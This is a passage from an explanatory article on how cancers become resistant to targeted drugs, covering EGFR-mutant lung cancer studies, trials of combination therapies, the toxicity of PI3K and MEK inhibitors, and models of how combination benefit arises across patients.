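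Killing most of the cells still reduces the number of new mutants, but by less than it would if the mutation rate stayed the same. If treatment leaves one cell in a hundred alive and each survivor mutates 50 times faster, the tumour produces half as many new mutants a day as before, rather than a hundredth as many.

If the drugs do cause extra mutations, another drug might prevent them. Russo and colleagues blocked REV1, one of the error-prone copying enzymes, in three colorectal cancer cell lines treated with cetuximab, alone or with dabrafenib. This delayed resistance or prevented it for as long as the experiment lasted, but they ran the experiment only once in each cell line.

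## Lung cancer with EGFR mutations: resistant cells before treatment and changes of cell type

In colorectal cancer, EGFR restarts the growth signal after a drug has blocked BRAF. In some lung cancers, EGFR itself carries the mutation that drives the tumour. These EGFR-mutant cancers make up about 12% of non-small-cell lung cancers in the United States, according to Dana-Farber's *Combination therapy may benefit patients with specific genetic subtype*. Non-small-cell lung cancer includes every common type except small-cell lung cancer, which grows faster and looks different under a microscope. Gefitinib and erlotinib, the first drugs that blocked EGFR from inside the cell, often shrink EGFR-mutant tumours, but the tumours then grow back.

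Hata, Niederst and colleagues (2016) report in *Tumor cells can follow distinct evolutionary paths to become resistant* that in 50–60% of these relapses, the cancer has a second EGFR mutation, T790M. This change to a single DNA letter alters the part of the protein where gefitinib and erlotinib bind, so they no longer block it. Other relapsed tumours have extra copies of MET, the receptor that also helps colorectal cancers resist treatment, and a few have turned into small-cell lung cancer. Laboratory experiments on these cancers can show whether a resistant cell existed before treatment or arose during it, which a patient's scans and biopsies rarely reveal.

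### Extra copies of MET before treatment

A cell with amplified MET can do without much of the signal from EGFR because MET switches on PI3K even while a drug is blocking EGFR. PI3K is a protein that starts a growth pathway separate from the RAS–RAF–MEK–ERK chain.

In *Pre-existence and clonal selection of MET amplification in EGFR mutant NSCLC*, Turke, Zejnullahu and colleagues (2010) looked for cells with extra copies of the MET gene before treatment. An ordinary test averages over the whole sample, so a few cells with many copies barely change the result. They therefore used fluorescent probes that stick to the MET gene to count its copies in individual cells. They found small groups of MET-amplified cells in cell lines and in patients' tumours that had never been exposed to an EGFR inhibitor.

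The surroundings of MET-amplified cells affect how fast they take over. HGF, the growth factor that activates MET, protected cells from EGFR inhibitors even when they had no extra copies of the MET gene. According to Dana-Farber, HGF also sped up the growth of the MET-amplified cells until they dominated the tumour.

When enough tumor cells have MET amplification for an ordinary test to detect it, EGFR inhibitors fail sooner. Among 200 patients with untreated metastatic cancer, six (3%) had detectable amplification at diagnosis. In those whom researchers could follow on an EGFR inhibitor, treatment failed after 1.0 to 6.4 months, compared with a median of about 13 months in patients with few copies of MET.

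Pasi Jänne and Jeffrey Engelman, who led the 2010 research, argued that patients with MET-amplified cells should take a MET inhibitor with an EGFR inhibitor from the start. Other patients could avoid the combination's extra side effects. Patients with MET-amplified cells would still need the EGFR inhibitor because tumours with altered MET often still depend on EGFR too, according to *Intrinsic Resistance to EGFR-Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors in EGFR-Mutant Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*.

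This kind of combination is weaker than the one in the multiplication argument. A MET inhibitor does little to a cell that doesn't rely on MET, so a cell with T790M survives gefitinib plus a MET inhibitor as easily as gefitinib alone. Suppose one cell in 100,000 has T790M and another one in 100,000 has amplified MET. Adding the MET inhibitor would only halve the resistant share, from two in 100,000 to one.

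### Following cells with DNA barcodes

DNA barcodes can reveal resistant cells even when researchers don't know what makes them resistant, whereas counting gene copies works for a change they already suspect. A barcode is a short random sequence that a modified virus inserts into a cell's DNA, and all the cell's descendants inherit it. ClonTracer, the set used in the lung cancer experiments, has about ten million different barcodes, each 30 letters long, according to *DNA Barcoding Technology for Lineage Recording and Tracing*.

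The test has four steps:

1. Researchers put a different barcode into each of a million or more cells.
2. They let the cells multiply, so that each barcode marks a family of cells.
3. They divide the cells among several cultures, each of which receives members of nearly every family.
4. They treat all the cultures with the same drug and read the barcodes of the cells that grow.

The pattern of barcodes depends on where the survivors came from.

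| Origin of the surviving cells | Barcodes after treatment |
|---|---|
| A few families were resistant before the cultures were divided | The same few barcodes in most cultures |
| Random mutations arose during treatment | A few barcodes, different in each culture |
| Any cell can enter a drug-tolerant state | Nearly all the original barcodes in every culture |

Chance can explain very little overlap between the resistant cell families in two cultures. If 50 out of a million families became resistant by chance in each culture, the expected number resistant in both would be 50 × 50/1,000,000, or 0.0025.

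Bhang, Ruddy and colleagues introduced the barcoding method ClonTracer in *Studying clonal dynamics in response to cancer therapy using high-complexity barcoding* (2015). They treated lung cancer cells with erlotinib and chronic myeloid leukaemia cells with imatinib. Most of the resistant cells came from small groups present before treatment, and CAP Today's summary for pathologists, *Molecular pathology selected abstracts* (2015), notes that new mutations could not account for the results. According to *Unraveling Tumor Heterogeneity by Using DNA Barcoding Technologies*, Bhang and colleagues concluded from the lung cancer experiment that combining drugs with different targets might prevent resistance.

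Hata and colleagues then used the barcodes to trace T790M. They labelled one to two million cells of PC9, a lung cancer cell line with an EGFR mutation, and grew them into five cultures of 20 million cells each. The average culture had at least ten cells per barcode, so fewer than one barcode in 20,000 would be missing from a given culture by chance. Under gefitinib, fast-growing cells with T790M appeared within two to three weeks. About 90% of the barcodes that became more common in one culture also did so in at least two others, and more than half did so in all five. Two more batches, barcoded separately, gave the same result.

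Matching barcodes show that the families differed before treatment, but they do not show whether the difference was a mutation or an inherited pattern of gene activity. Here the T790M test showed that it was a mutation by identifying T790M in the cells that grew.

### How common the resistant cells were

To estimate the frequency of T790M, Hata and colleagues divided PC9 cells into more than 1,200 wells of 5,000 cells each and added gefitinib. After two weeks, 5–10% of the wells contained a fast-growing colony. All 50 colonies they tested had T790M.

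If the resistant cells were scattered at random, then by these figures roughly one cell in 50,000 to 100,000 founded a colony. The researchers estimated that one cell in 25,000 to 50,000 carried T790M. The two rates would be consistent if about half of the cells with T790M died or failed to grow. By the researchers' estimate, each barcoded culture started with 400 to 800 resistant cells.

This is around 100 times the share predicted for a single letter change in the calculation for the 22 patients. PC9 cells have eight to ten copies of the EGFR gene, and T790M in any one of them is enough for resistance, which explains a factor of almost ten. The rest may be due to the cell line's long history in laboratories, where its cells have divided many more times.

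The extra copies of the gene also make the mutation harder to detect. If each cell has ten copies and one cell in 50,000 has T790M in one of them, only one copy in 500,000 has the mutation. The most sensitive test that Hata and colleagues describe can detect about one mutated copy in 20,000, and ordinary sequencing about one in 1,000.

Not every cancer has these resistant cells before treatment. The researchers repeated the test with MGH119, a cell line from a patient who had not yet been treated, and saw no early colonies. When they added a few resistant cells, colonies appeared within two to three weeks, so the test would probably have detected any that were already there. Evidence from patients is less certain. Several groups have reported rare T790M mutations in untreated tumours, but the chemicals used to preserve tissue can damage DNA and produce false mutations, which may explain many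 of these reports.

### Survivors without a resistance mutation

After two weeks, most of the wells of PC9 cells had no resistant colony but still contained a small number of drug-tolerant persisters. Sharma and colleagues had described these cells in 2010, in *A chromatin-mediated reversible drug-tolerant state in cancer cell subpopulations*. The researchers gave PC9 cells an EGFR inhibitor at 100 times the concentration that normally halves cell growth. Between 0.3% and 5% of the cells survived, according to *Cancer drug pan-resistance*.

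Several observations suggest that these cells did not survive because of a mutation:

- They became sensitive again soon after the researchers removed the drug.
- They had no new mutation or extra copies of EGFR, and they did not make more MET. Persisters also appeared in populations grown from a single drug-sensitive cell, as *Adaptive chromatin remodeling and transcriptional changes of the functional kinome* reports.
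- Drugs that alter how tightly a cell packs its DNA reduced their number. Packing affects which genes a cell can use, so this points to a change in gene activity.

Barcodes support the same conclusion in other lung cancers. In human tumours growing in mice, nearly all the barcode families remained among the persisters after treatment with lorlatinib, which blocks the growth protein ALK, or sotorasib, which blocks mutated KRAS. If only a few families had been able to tolerate the drugs, most of the barcodes would have disappeared.

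Persisters are also far more common than mutants. In a tumour of 10¹⁰ cells, a T790M frequency of one in 50,000 would mean 200,000 mutant cells, whereas a persister frequency of 3% would mean 300 million persisters. Sharma and colleagues found that their persisters also survived cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that damages DNA and does not target EGFR.

Some persisters divide during treatment, and each division is another opportunity for a permanent resistance mutation. About 20% of persisters went back to dividing normally while the drug was still present, according to *Biomarkers of Response to Neoadjuvant Androgen Deprivation in Localised Prostate Cancer*, and even these cells regained their sensitivity after a period without the drug. *Advancements in prospective single-cell lineage barcoding and their applications in research* describes a later barcode experiment with osimertinib, a newer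 EGFR inhibitor, in which a rare group of persisters also kept dividing.

### From persister to resistant mutant

Hata and colleagues kept 16 groups of PC9 persisters under gefitinib to see whether this would happen. After 12 to 16 weeks, the cells were partly resistant but still had no detectable T790M. By the time they were fully resistant, five of the 16 groups had acquired the mutation. Some of the other groups had mutations in NRAS, KRAS, BRAF or RET, another growth receptor, but only in a minority of cells, and it was unclear what role these mutations played in the resistance.

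Cells with the T790M mutation took over quickly once they appeared. In one cell line, they made up 6% of the population after 22 weeks of treatment and dominated it within another month.

To exclude the few T790M cells that might have been present from the start, the researchers grew new populations from single cells. None of ten such populations produced early colonies, but when the researchers kept 14 groups from one population under gefitinib for up to 40 weeks, eight acquired T790M. They also added single resistant cells to similar groups, and most of these formed colonies within two weeks. From the times at which these colonies appeared, they calculated a probability of 0.006 that the late mutants came from resistant cells they had missed.

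New mutants were still uncommon in any one group. In a larger experiment, Hata and colleagues treated 484 groups of 5,000 cells for 16 weeks. By then, 203 groups had enough cells to test, and three of these had T790M. Their mathematical model assumes about 150 persisters per group, so there was one new mutant for every 10,000 to 24,000 persisters, depending on whether the untested groups are counted. If a tumour with 300 million persisters behaved the same way, it would produce at least 12,000 new T790M mutants in 16 weeks. Most tumours have fewer copies of EGFR than PC9 cells and would probably produce fewer mutants, but even a hundredth of that number would be enough for a relapse.

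Two drug experiments show that the sources of resistance need different treatments. WZ4002, an experimental drug that blocks EGFR even when it carries the T790M mutation, prevented all the early colonies but left persisters. Gefitinib combined with a drug against the IGF-1 receptor, another growth receptor, eliminated the persisters, but colonies from existing T790M cells grew as before.

How a resistant cell arose can also affect how well the next drug works. WZ4002 killed many of the T790M cells that had existed before treatment, but mostly only stopped the growth of those that had developed from persisters. Hata and colleagues found a similar difference among seven cell lines from patients who had relapsed with T790M. Three were very sensitive to WZ4002 and four were not. The least sensitive came from the patients whose first treatment had lasted longest, as expected if their resistance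 had developed slowly from persisters, but seven cell lines are too few to establish this. Adding navitoclax, which blocks two proteins that prevent cell death, made WZ4002 kill more of the less sensitive cells and shrank their tumours in mice.

### Turning into small-cell lung cancer

A cell with T790M still needs EGFR, so a drug that fits the altered protein can stop it. But some cancers stop depending on EGFR. When researchers took new biopsies from 37 patients whose cancers had become resistant to EGFR inhibitors, five of the tumours (14%) had turned into small-cell lung cancer. In a larger series of 155 patients who also had new biopsies after resistance developed, the share was about 3%. Routine practice may miss some cases, because a blood test for mutations does not show what type of cell the DNA came from.

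The transformed tumours still had the original EGFR mutation, so they had developed from the original cancer. But small-cell cancer cells usually make little EGFR and do not need its signal. A stronger EGFR inhibitor cannot help against such cells, and neither can an antibody that binds to the outside of the receptor, or a combination of two or three of these drugs. The cells are cross-resistant to the drugs even though the drugs' target has not changed.

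Transformed cancers usually lack working copies of RB1 and of TP53, a gene that helps cells respond to DNA damage. The same is true of nearly all cancers that begin as small-cell cancers. The RB1 protein prevents a cell from copying its DNA until growth signals, including those from EGFR, switch the protein off. A cell that has lost RB1 has therefore lost one of the main ways EGFR controls its division.

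Losing both TP53 and RB1 is not enough to turn a cell into small-cell cancer. Many EGFR-mutated tumours that have lost both genes never transform, although they are much more likely to do so than other tumours. In some transformed cancers, both genes were already defective before the patient took an EGFR inhibitor. The mutations may prepare a cell for the change, but the cell must also switch many other genes on or off. The relapse would then result partly from pre-existing mutations and partly from phenotypic plasticity.

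The five transformed tumours responded to the usual chemotherapy for small-cell cancer. A drug that would be a poor choice for the original cancer can therefore become the right one after relapse. Giving it to everyone from the start would expose most patients to its side effects even though their tumours would never transform.

Other relapsed tumours in the series of 37 had changed less completely. Their cells had lost some features of the tightly connected cells that line the lung and become more like the mobile cells of connective tissue. Hata and colleagues found that genes linked to this change were more active in persisters and in a resistant cell line that had developed from them.

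### Closing the T790M route

Osimertinib blocks EGFR with or without T790M, so it closes the most common route to resistance. Doctors first gave it to patients who had relapsed with that mutation. The FLAURA trial then compared it with gefitinib or erlotinib as a first treatment. Median progression-free survival was 18.9 months with osimertinib and 10.2 months with the older drugs.

The cancers still came back, but through other resistance mechanisms. *Intrinsic Resistance to EGFR-Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors in EGFR-Mutant Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports altered MET in about 5% of tumours that resist older EGFR inhibitors and 20% of those that resist osimertinib. *Mechanisms of Resistance to Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Inhibitors* puts the figure for the older drugs at up to 20%, so the increase may be smaller. Some tumours acquire C797S, a mutation at the point where osimertinib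 attaches to EGFR.

One patient's cancer often becomes resistant in several ways. *Clonal evolution and heterogeneity of osimertinib acquired resistance* (2020) sampled several parts of each patient's cancer, in some cases after death. Most patients had acquired at least two kinds of resistance, either together or one after the other. Six of the nine who had taken osimertinib as their first treatment had MET amplification, but only in some parts of the cancer. This figure is probably high partly because the study sampled many sites instead of taking a single biopsy.

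### Two combinations as first treatment

Two large trials have added other drugs to this kind of EGFR inhibitor from the start of treatment. MARIPOSA combined lazertinib, which works much like osimertinib, with amivantamab, an antibody that binds to both EGFR and MET. This combination was meant to block two of the main ways cancers escape osimertinib. FLAURA2 combined osimertinib with chemotherapy (pemetrexed plus either cisplatin or carboplatin). Both trials compared their combination with osimertinib alone, and both published survival results in 2025.

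| | MARIPOSA: amivantamab and lazertinib v osimertinib | FLAURA2: osimertinib and chemotherapy v osimertinib |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 858 | 557 |
| Median progression-free survival, months | 23.7 v 16.6 | 25.5 v 16.7 |
| Hazard ratio, progression or death | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Median survival, months | Not reached v 36.7 | 47.5 v 37.6 |
| Hazard ratio, death | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Patients with severe side effects | 80% v 52% | 70% v 34% |

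"Not reached" means that more than half of the patients were still expected to be alive at the end of follow-up. If death rates stayed constant, a hazard ratio of 0.75 would lengthen a median survival of 36.7 months to about 49 months. Patients in a third arm of MARIPOSA took lazertinib alone and did about as well as those on osimertinib, so amivantamab probably accounts for most of the gain.

Amivantamab made the types of resistance it was meant to block less common. Researchers compared tumour DNA in patients' blood before and after treatment. New MET amplification appeared in about 4% of patients on the amivantamab combination and 14% of those on osimertinib. New resistance mutations in EGFR, such as C797S, appeared in about 1% and 8%, respectively.

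These two routes explained at most about 22% of the relapses on osimertinib, so blocking both completely would not have prevented most of them. No single change explained the rest. Some patients had other changes, including in the RAS and PI3K pathways, and in many the blood test found no cause. Persisters and changes of cell type could account for some of these cases, but a test for mutations is badly suited to finding either.

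Amivantamab blocks EGFR from outside the cell, while lazertinib blocks it from inside. Amivantamab also attracts immune cells to the tumour. Part of its benefit may come from these actions rather than from blocking resistance pathways, but the trial cannot separate the effects.

Chemotherapy lengthened life by about as much in FLAURA2, even though it did not target any particular kind of resistance. As in colorectal cancer, it may still kill cells that have restored their growth signal by another route. It is less likely to kill the slowly dividing persisters. The two trials' control groups had similar results, which makes comparing the trials fairer than usual, but neither trial tested the combinations against each other.

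Both combinations were much harder on patients than osimertinib alone. Amivantamab often caused rashes, infections around the nails and reactions during the infusion. Blood clots in the veins affected 37% of patients on the amivantamab combination and 9% of those on osimertinib, and doctors now often add a blood thinner for the first four months. In FLAURA2, many of the severe side effects were low blood counts, a common result of chemotherapy. Doctors could usually manage these problems by pausing treatment or lowering doses.

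## PI3K and MEK inhibitors: a combination patients could not tolerate at effective doses

Combining drugs against PI3K and MEK caused side effects that doctors could not make manageable by pausing treatment or lowering doses. The two proteins belong to different growth pathways, and each pathway can partly make up for the loss of the other, so blocking both looked like a good way to prevent resistance. The combination shrank tumours in mice, but most patients could take it only at reduced doses, which still made many of them ill and seldom shrank their tumours.

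### Two pathways that compensate for each other

Growth receptors such as EGFR switch on both the RAS–RAF–MEK–ERK pathway and a second pathway, in which PI3K activates AKT, which activates mTOR. The second pathway makes the cell produce proteins and fats and helps it survive.

*mTOR Cross-Talk in Cancer and Potential for Combination Therapy* reports that MEK inhibitors can strengthen AKT's response to a growth factor. AKT also restrains RAF, so a drug that lowers AKT activity can increase ERK signalling. *Will PI3K pathway inhibitors be effective as single agents* reports this kind of compensation in patients, whose tumours had much more active ERK when they took everolimus, which blocks part of mTOR's activity. However, blocking MEK can also restore PTEN, a protein that opposes PI3K, in which case one drug weakens both pathways.

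*Effective Use of PI3K and MEK Inhibitors to Treat Mutant K-Ras G12D* (Engelman, Chen and colleagues, 2008) describes tests of the combination in mice with lung tumours. *Combination Treatment with MEK and AKT Inhibitors Is More Effective* reports that tumours with a KRAS mutation shrank markedly in these mice, more than the drugs' separate effects would suggest. At the time, no targeted drug had worked against cancers with KRAS mutations. These included nearly 30% of non-small-cell lung cancers and most pancreatic cancers, according to Dana-Farber's *Combining targeted therapy drugs may treat previously resistant tumors*.

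In *K-RAS Mutant Pancreatic Tumors Show Higher Sensitivity to MEK than to PI3K*, the PI3K inhibitor pictilisib and the MEK inhibitor selumetinib together also shrank human pancreatic tumours in mice. Tumours grew 41% as much as untreated ones with pictilisib alone, and 33% as much with a low dose of selumetinib alone.

Other laboratory results were less encouraging. *Dual Inhibition of MEK and PI3K Pathway* describes an experiment with 40 colorectal cancers transplanted from patients into mice. The two drugs together stabilised 70% of the tumours, compared with 27.5% and 42.5% for the single drugs, but did not shrink them substantially. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the combination worked well in cell cultures but poorly in mice. *MEK Inhibition in Glioblastoma* attributes the poor results in mice largely to the PI3K inhibitors, which were toxic and did not reach the brain well.

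### Three trials in patients

Early trials of a combination test which doses patients can tolerate. Doctors give a low dose to a few patients and raise it for each new group until too many patients have dose-limiting side effects, which are serious enough to rule out a higher dose. The table compares the resulting doses with the doses patients tolerated of each drug alone.

| | Pimasertib and voxtalisib | Trametinib and buparlisib | Cobimetinib and pictilisib |
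|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 146 | 113 | 178 |
| MEK inhibitor (named first), share of single-drug dose | 43–70% | 75% | 67% |
| PI3K inhibitor, share of single-drug dose | 78% | 60% | 30% |
| Dose-limiting side effects | Rash, nausea, vomiting, fatigue, detached retina, signs of liver damage | Mouth sores, diarrhoea, difficulty swallowing, signs of muscle damage | Fatigue with diarrhoea, dehydration, allergic reaction, signs of muscle damage |
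| Patients whose tumours shrank substantially | 6 of 110 | Ovary: 6 of 21; lung: 1 of 17; pancreas: none | 2 of 177 |

The first column comes from *A phase Ib dose-escalation and expansion study of the oral MEK inhibitor* (Schram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2018). The share for pimasertib is a range because earlier patients had taken it on two schedules, both with days off. Voxtalisib, which blocks mTOR as well as PI3K, also raised the amount of pimasertib in the blood by up to 49% on average, so the real reduction in pimasertib was probably smaller than the one in the table.

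Even at the recommended dose, 73% of patients had to interrupt treatment, 20% needed a lower dose and 26% stopped because of side effects. Across the whole trial, three quarters had diarrhoea and half had nausea. About a third had eye problems, mostly partial detachment of the retina, and in 27% the heart pumped less strongly. Both problems were reversible. Most patients (72%) stopped mainly because their cancer had grown, and the median time on treatment was only six weeks.

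The results for buparlisib and trametinib come from *A phase Ib dose-escalation study of the oral pan-PI3K inhibitor buparlisib (BKM120)* (2015), which reports severe side effects in 65% of patients. For cobimetinib and pictilisib, the table gives the highest tolerated dose on a schedule of three weeks of treatment and one week off. That trial ended early without finding a dose and schedule to recommend for further study, according to its registry entry, *Safety, Tolerability and Pharmacokinetics of Cobimetinib in Combination With Pictilisib*. The single-drug doses of buparlisib and pictilisib come from *Targeting PI3K in cancer*.

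Ovarian cancer was a partial exception. In addition to the six responses to buparlisib and trametinib, a trial of buparlisib with the MEK inhibitor binimetinib reported six responses in ovarian cancers with RAS or BRAF mutations. But none of these trials compared the combination with a MEK inhibitor alone, so it is unclear how much the PI3K inhibitor added. A randomised trial of pimasertib with or without voxtalisib in low-grade ovarian cancer could have answered this, but it ended about halfway through recruitment. *Combination Therapy Approach to Overcome the Resistance to PI3K Pathway Inhibitors* links the early end to the number of patients who stopped treatment. By 2018, nobody was actively developing the pair for ovarian cancer.

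### A narrow therapeutic window

The therapeutic window is the range between the lowest dose that controls a disease and the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The window for combined PI3K and MEK inhibitors is narrow or may not exist, because healthy cells use the same two pathways. The skin and gut need growth signals to renew themselves, and PI3K carries the insulin signal that controls blood sugar.

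Schram and colleagues list several side effects that both kinds of drug cause, including fatigue, nausea, diarrhoea and rash. A patient who can tolerate mild diarrhoea from one drug may not tolerate the diarrhoea caused by two. *Dynamic Modeling and Analysis of the Cross-Talk between Insulin/AKT and MAPK/ERK* also reports that blocking mTOR raises ERK activity in normal cells as well as in cancer cells. If this response protects healthy tissue from one drug, adding the second would remove that protection.

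The mouse experiments provided little evidence of these problems. According to Schram and colleagues, mice tolerate drugs against the MEK–ERK chain better than people do, so a dose that shrinks a mouse's tumour may be more than a patient can tolerate.

The method for choosing doses also missed part of the harm. Researchers counted dose-limiting side effects only during the first three weeks, but patients were meant to take the drugs every day for as long as the drugs worked. Months of mild nausea can make treatment unbearable without counting as a severe side effect. In the trial of binimetinib and buparlisib, the recommended dose included 80% of buparlisib's single-drug dose, which looked promising. But intolerable side effects developed after the monitoring period, and 32 of the 89 patients stopped treatment because of side effects.

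Choosing drugs with different side effects does not always help. *Combination Therapy Approach to Overcome the Resistance to PI3K Pathway Inhibitors* describes a trial that paired samotolisib, which blocks PI3K and mTOR, with prexasertib, which blocks a protein that helps cells repair damaged DNA before they divide. The researchers expected mainly high blood sugar and gut problems from the first drug and low blood counts from the second. Although they also lowered the doses, severe side effects were still common among the 53 patients, and tumours shrank in 15.3%.

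Low doses may not be the only reason that PI3K and MEK inhibitors failed. Tests in the cobimetinib and pictilisib trial confirmed that the drugs blocked both pathways. Yet scans of the tumours' sugar use, an early sign of response, looked similar to scans from patients on cobimetinib alone. Perhaps the block was too weak or too brief to kill the cancer cells, or perhaps many of these tumours could survive without either pathway. Both explanations are consistent with the colorectal tumours in mice that stopped growing but did not shrink.

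### How half doses let resistant cells grow

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a cancer grows by 4% a day without treatment. At full dose, each drug kills 6% of sensitive cells a day, and at half dose it kills 3%. The patient can tolerate one drug at full dose or both at half dose. The table shows the approximate daily change in the number of cells.

| Type of cell | Drug A alone, full dose | Both drugs, full dose | Both drugs, half dose |
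|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to both drugs | −2% | −8% | −2% |
| Partly resistant to A, which kills a quarter as many | +2.5% | −3.5% | +0.25% |
| Completely resistant to A | +4% | −2% | +1% |

At full doses, drug B kills the cells that resist drug A, so the chances of resistance to each drug multiply. At half doses, B is too weak to kill them alone, so a cell with even partial resistance to A can keep dividing. The chances of resistance to the two drugs then add up instead of multiplying, as also happens with BRAF and EGFR inhibitors in colorectal cancer.

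The weaker combination would still delay a relapse, because cells completely resistant to A would double about every 69 days instead of every 17 days under A alone. The calculation also assumes that half the dose has half the effect. Some drugs keep most of their effect at half dose, while others lose nearly all of it, so researchers need to measure the effect of a reduced dose for each drug.

### Breaks in treatment

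If cancer cells depend on a growth signal more than healthy cells do, short bursts of treatment might kill the cancer and let healthy cells recover between doses. Intermittent dosing of cobimetinib and pictilisib worked in mice, according to *Onco-immunomodulatory properties of pharmacological interference with RAS-RAF-MEK-ERK pathway hyperactivation*, but patients tolerated it poorly and it had little effect on their tumours. The breaks did allow larger individual doses. On one schedule, patients could take 125 mg of cobimetinib with 180 mg of pictilisib, compared with 40 mg and 100 mg when they took both daily for three weeks out of four.

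Breaks can also give the cancer time to recover. *Intermittent BRAF inhibition in advanced BRAF mutated melanoma* reports a trial in which 70 patients took vemurafenib and cobimetinib. After three cycles of the standard schedule, half of them switched to a schedule with longer breaks, two weeks for vemurafenib and three for cobimetinib. Their median progression-free survival was 6.9 months, compared with 16.2 months for those who stayed on the standard schedule. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but severe side effects were almost as common with the longer breaks, affecting 39.9% of patients compared with 42.8% of the others.

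Intermittent dosing has worked better for avutometinib, a drug that blocks both RAF and MEK. Toxicity limited its early development under the name CH5126766, according to The ASCO Post, and researchers then tested it two or three times a week. In May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved twice-weekly avutometinib for low-grade ovarian cancers with a KRAS mutation that have come back after treatment. Patients take it with defactinib, which blocks FAK, a protein that can help cancer cells survive when a drug blocks RAF and MEK. In the trial that supported the approval, which had no control group, the two drugs shrank tumours substantially in 44% of 57 patients. This suggests that intermittent dosing can make a toxic drug usable, but it has not yet been shown to do so for PI3K and MEK inhibitors combined.

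### Drugs that spare healthy cells

Cancer drugs come closest to the selectivity of HIV drugs when they act mainly on a mutated protein. BRAF inhibitors act this way, and the extra signalling they cause in healthy skin partly offsets the harm from a MEK inhibitor. *Targeting the ERK Signaling Pathway in Melanoma* reports that patients could take 60 mg of the MEK inhibitor cobimetinib a day with the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib. With the PI3K inhibitor pictilisib, patients could take 40 mg of cobimetinib on the same schedule.

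Researchers have tried to use this effect in melanomas without a BRAF mutation by adding a low dose of dabrafenib to protect the skin from trametinib. In *A Phase 2 Clinical Trial of Trametinib and Low-Dose Dabrafenib*, only one of 16 patients with an NRAS mutation responded. Dabrafenib may have activated the chain in the cancer cells too, protecting them from trametinib.

PI3K inhibitors have become more selective, but they can still affect healthy cells. Alpelisib acts mainly on PI3Kα, the form that is often mutated in breast cancer, but it also blocks the normal version, which healthy cells use to respond to insulin. *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel* reports high blood sugar in 58% of 19 patients who took alpelisib with chemotherapy. The highest tolerated dose was 150 mg, half of alpelisib's usual dose, and the researchers did not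 go on to the planned second part of the trial.

Inavolisib blocks PI3Kα and also makes cells break down the mutated version. In the INAVO120 trial, patients with PI3Kα-mutated breast cancer took it with palbociclib, which blocks CDK4 and CDK6, and the hormone-blocking drug fulvestrant. In results from 2025, their median survival was 34.0 months, compared with 27.0 months for those who took only the other two drugs. A PI3K inhibitor can therefore be useful in a combination, although high blood sugar remained common and the trial did not include a MEK inhibitor.

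Antibody–drug conjugates instead use an antibody to carry a toxic drug to cells that have a particular protein on their surface, so the drug's target does not need to be unique to the cancer. If the tumour has much more of the surface protein than healthy tissue does, more of the drug reaches the cancer. Some newer conjugates carry two different drugs on one antibody. *From Unmet Medical Need to Drug Candidate*, a 2026 review by two employees of a biotechnology company, names KH815 as one that has reached a first trial in patients. Both drugs depend on the same antibody, so a cancer cell that stops making the surface protein can escape both.

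## Urothelial cancer: how much a second drug adds for the same patient

Even when patients can take two drugs at full dose and do better than patients on one, the second drug may not have delayed resistance in anyone. Tumours differ in which drugs they respond to, so a patient who takes two drugs has two chances of getting one that works. The average result therefore improves even if nobody benefits from both.

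Researchers test whether a second drug does more than this by comparing the results of a combination with those of each drug alone. A comparison from June 2026 covers urothelial cancer, which starts in the lining of the bladder and urinary tract. All of the combinations include immunotherapy, and most also include chemotherapy, so the results apply to pairs of targeted drugs only by analogy.

### Two chances that one drug works

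Suppose that drug A shrinks the tumours of a share *a* of patients and drug B those of a share *b*. If a response to one drug says nothing about the response to the other, both drugs fail in (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of patients. The share *Y* who respond to at least one drug is:

*Y* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

With response rates of 30% and 40%, *Y* is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58, or 58%. Hwangbo, Patterson and colleagues (2023), in *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer*, trace this calculation to a 1961 study of acute leukaemia. The calculation resembles the multiplication argument, but multiplies chances across patients instead of across the cells of one tumour. Researchers call the benefit independent action, because each patient benefits from whichever drug works better for them.

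A second drug adds less if both drugs tend to work in the same patients. Of 100 patients, 30 respond to drug A and 40 to drug B. If the responses are unrelated, 12 patients respond to both and 58 to at least one. If 20 respond to both, only 50 respond to at least one. If all 30 who respond to A also respond to B, the combination helps 40 patients, no more than B alone.

Doctors cannot measure this overlap directly, because they can test only one first treatment on each patient's cancer. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, therefore used data from human tumours grown in mice, where researchers can implant pieces of one tumour in several mice and give each mouse a different drug. Among 41 stomach cancers, 27% went at least three months without progression on the PI3K inhibitor alpelisib, and 17% did so on an experimental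 antibody–drug conjugate. If each tumour had received whichever drug suited it better, the figure would have been 41%, which means that only one tumour can have gone that long on both drugs.

Across all the drugs in the mouse data, the correlation between tumours' responses to two drugs averaged 0.37, where 0 means the responses are unrelated and 1 means the tumours rank in the same order for both drugs. It was 0.28 for a targeted drug and a chemotherapy drug, and 0.51 for drugs with related targets.

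Independent action can produce a large benefit. In a melanoma trial, median progression-free survival was 3.0 months with ipilimumab, 7.1 months with nivolumab and 12.9 months with both. Palmer and Sorger simulated patients who each got the better of their two single-drug results. Their simulated median was 14.3 months if responses to the two drugs were unrelated and 12.7 months if the correlation was 0.25.

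But few drug pairs work this well. In the mouse data, Palmer and Sorger expected fewer than 5% of possible pairs to do better than the best single drug for that type of cancer.

### Additivity and synergy

A combination is additive if both drugs' effects add up in the same patient, and synergistic if the result is better than that. For progression-free survival, adding the effects means adding the times. Doctors usually discover progression at a scheduled scan, so even a patient whose drug does nothing appears to have a month or two without progression. Hwangbo and colleagues subtract this time once, to avoid counting it twice:

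time on both drugs = time on A + time on B − time without effective treatment

The table applies both rules to four invented patients whose first scan is at two months.

| Patient | Drug A alone, months | Drug B alone, months | Both, independent action | Both, additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

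Independent action and additivity make different predictions only for patient 3, who benefits from both drugs. When most patients respond well to at most one drug, the two rules predict nearly the same result, so it is hard to tell them apart in a trial.

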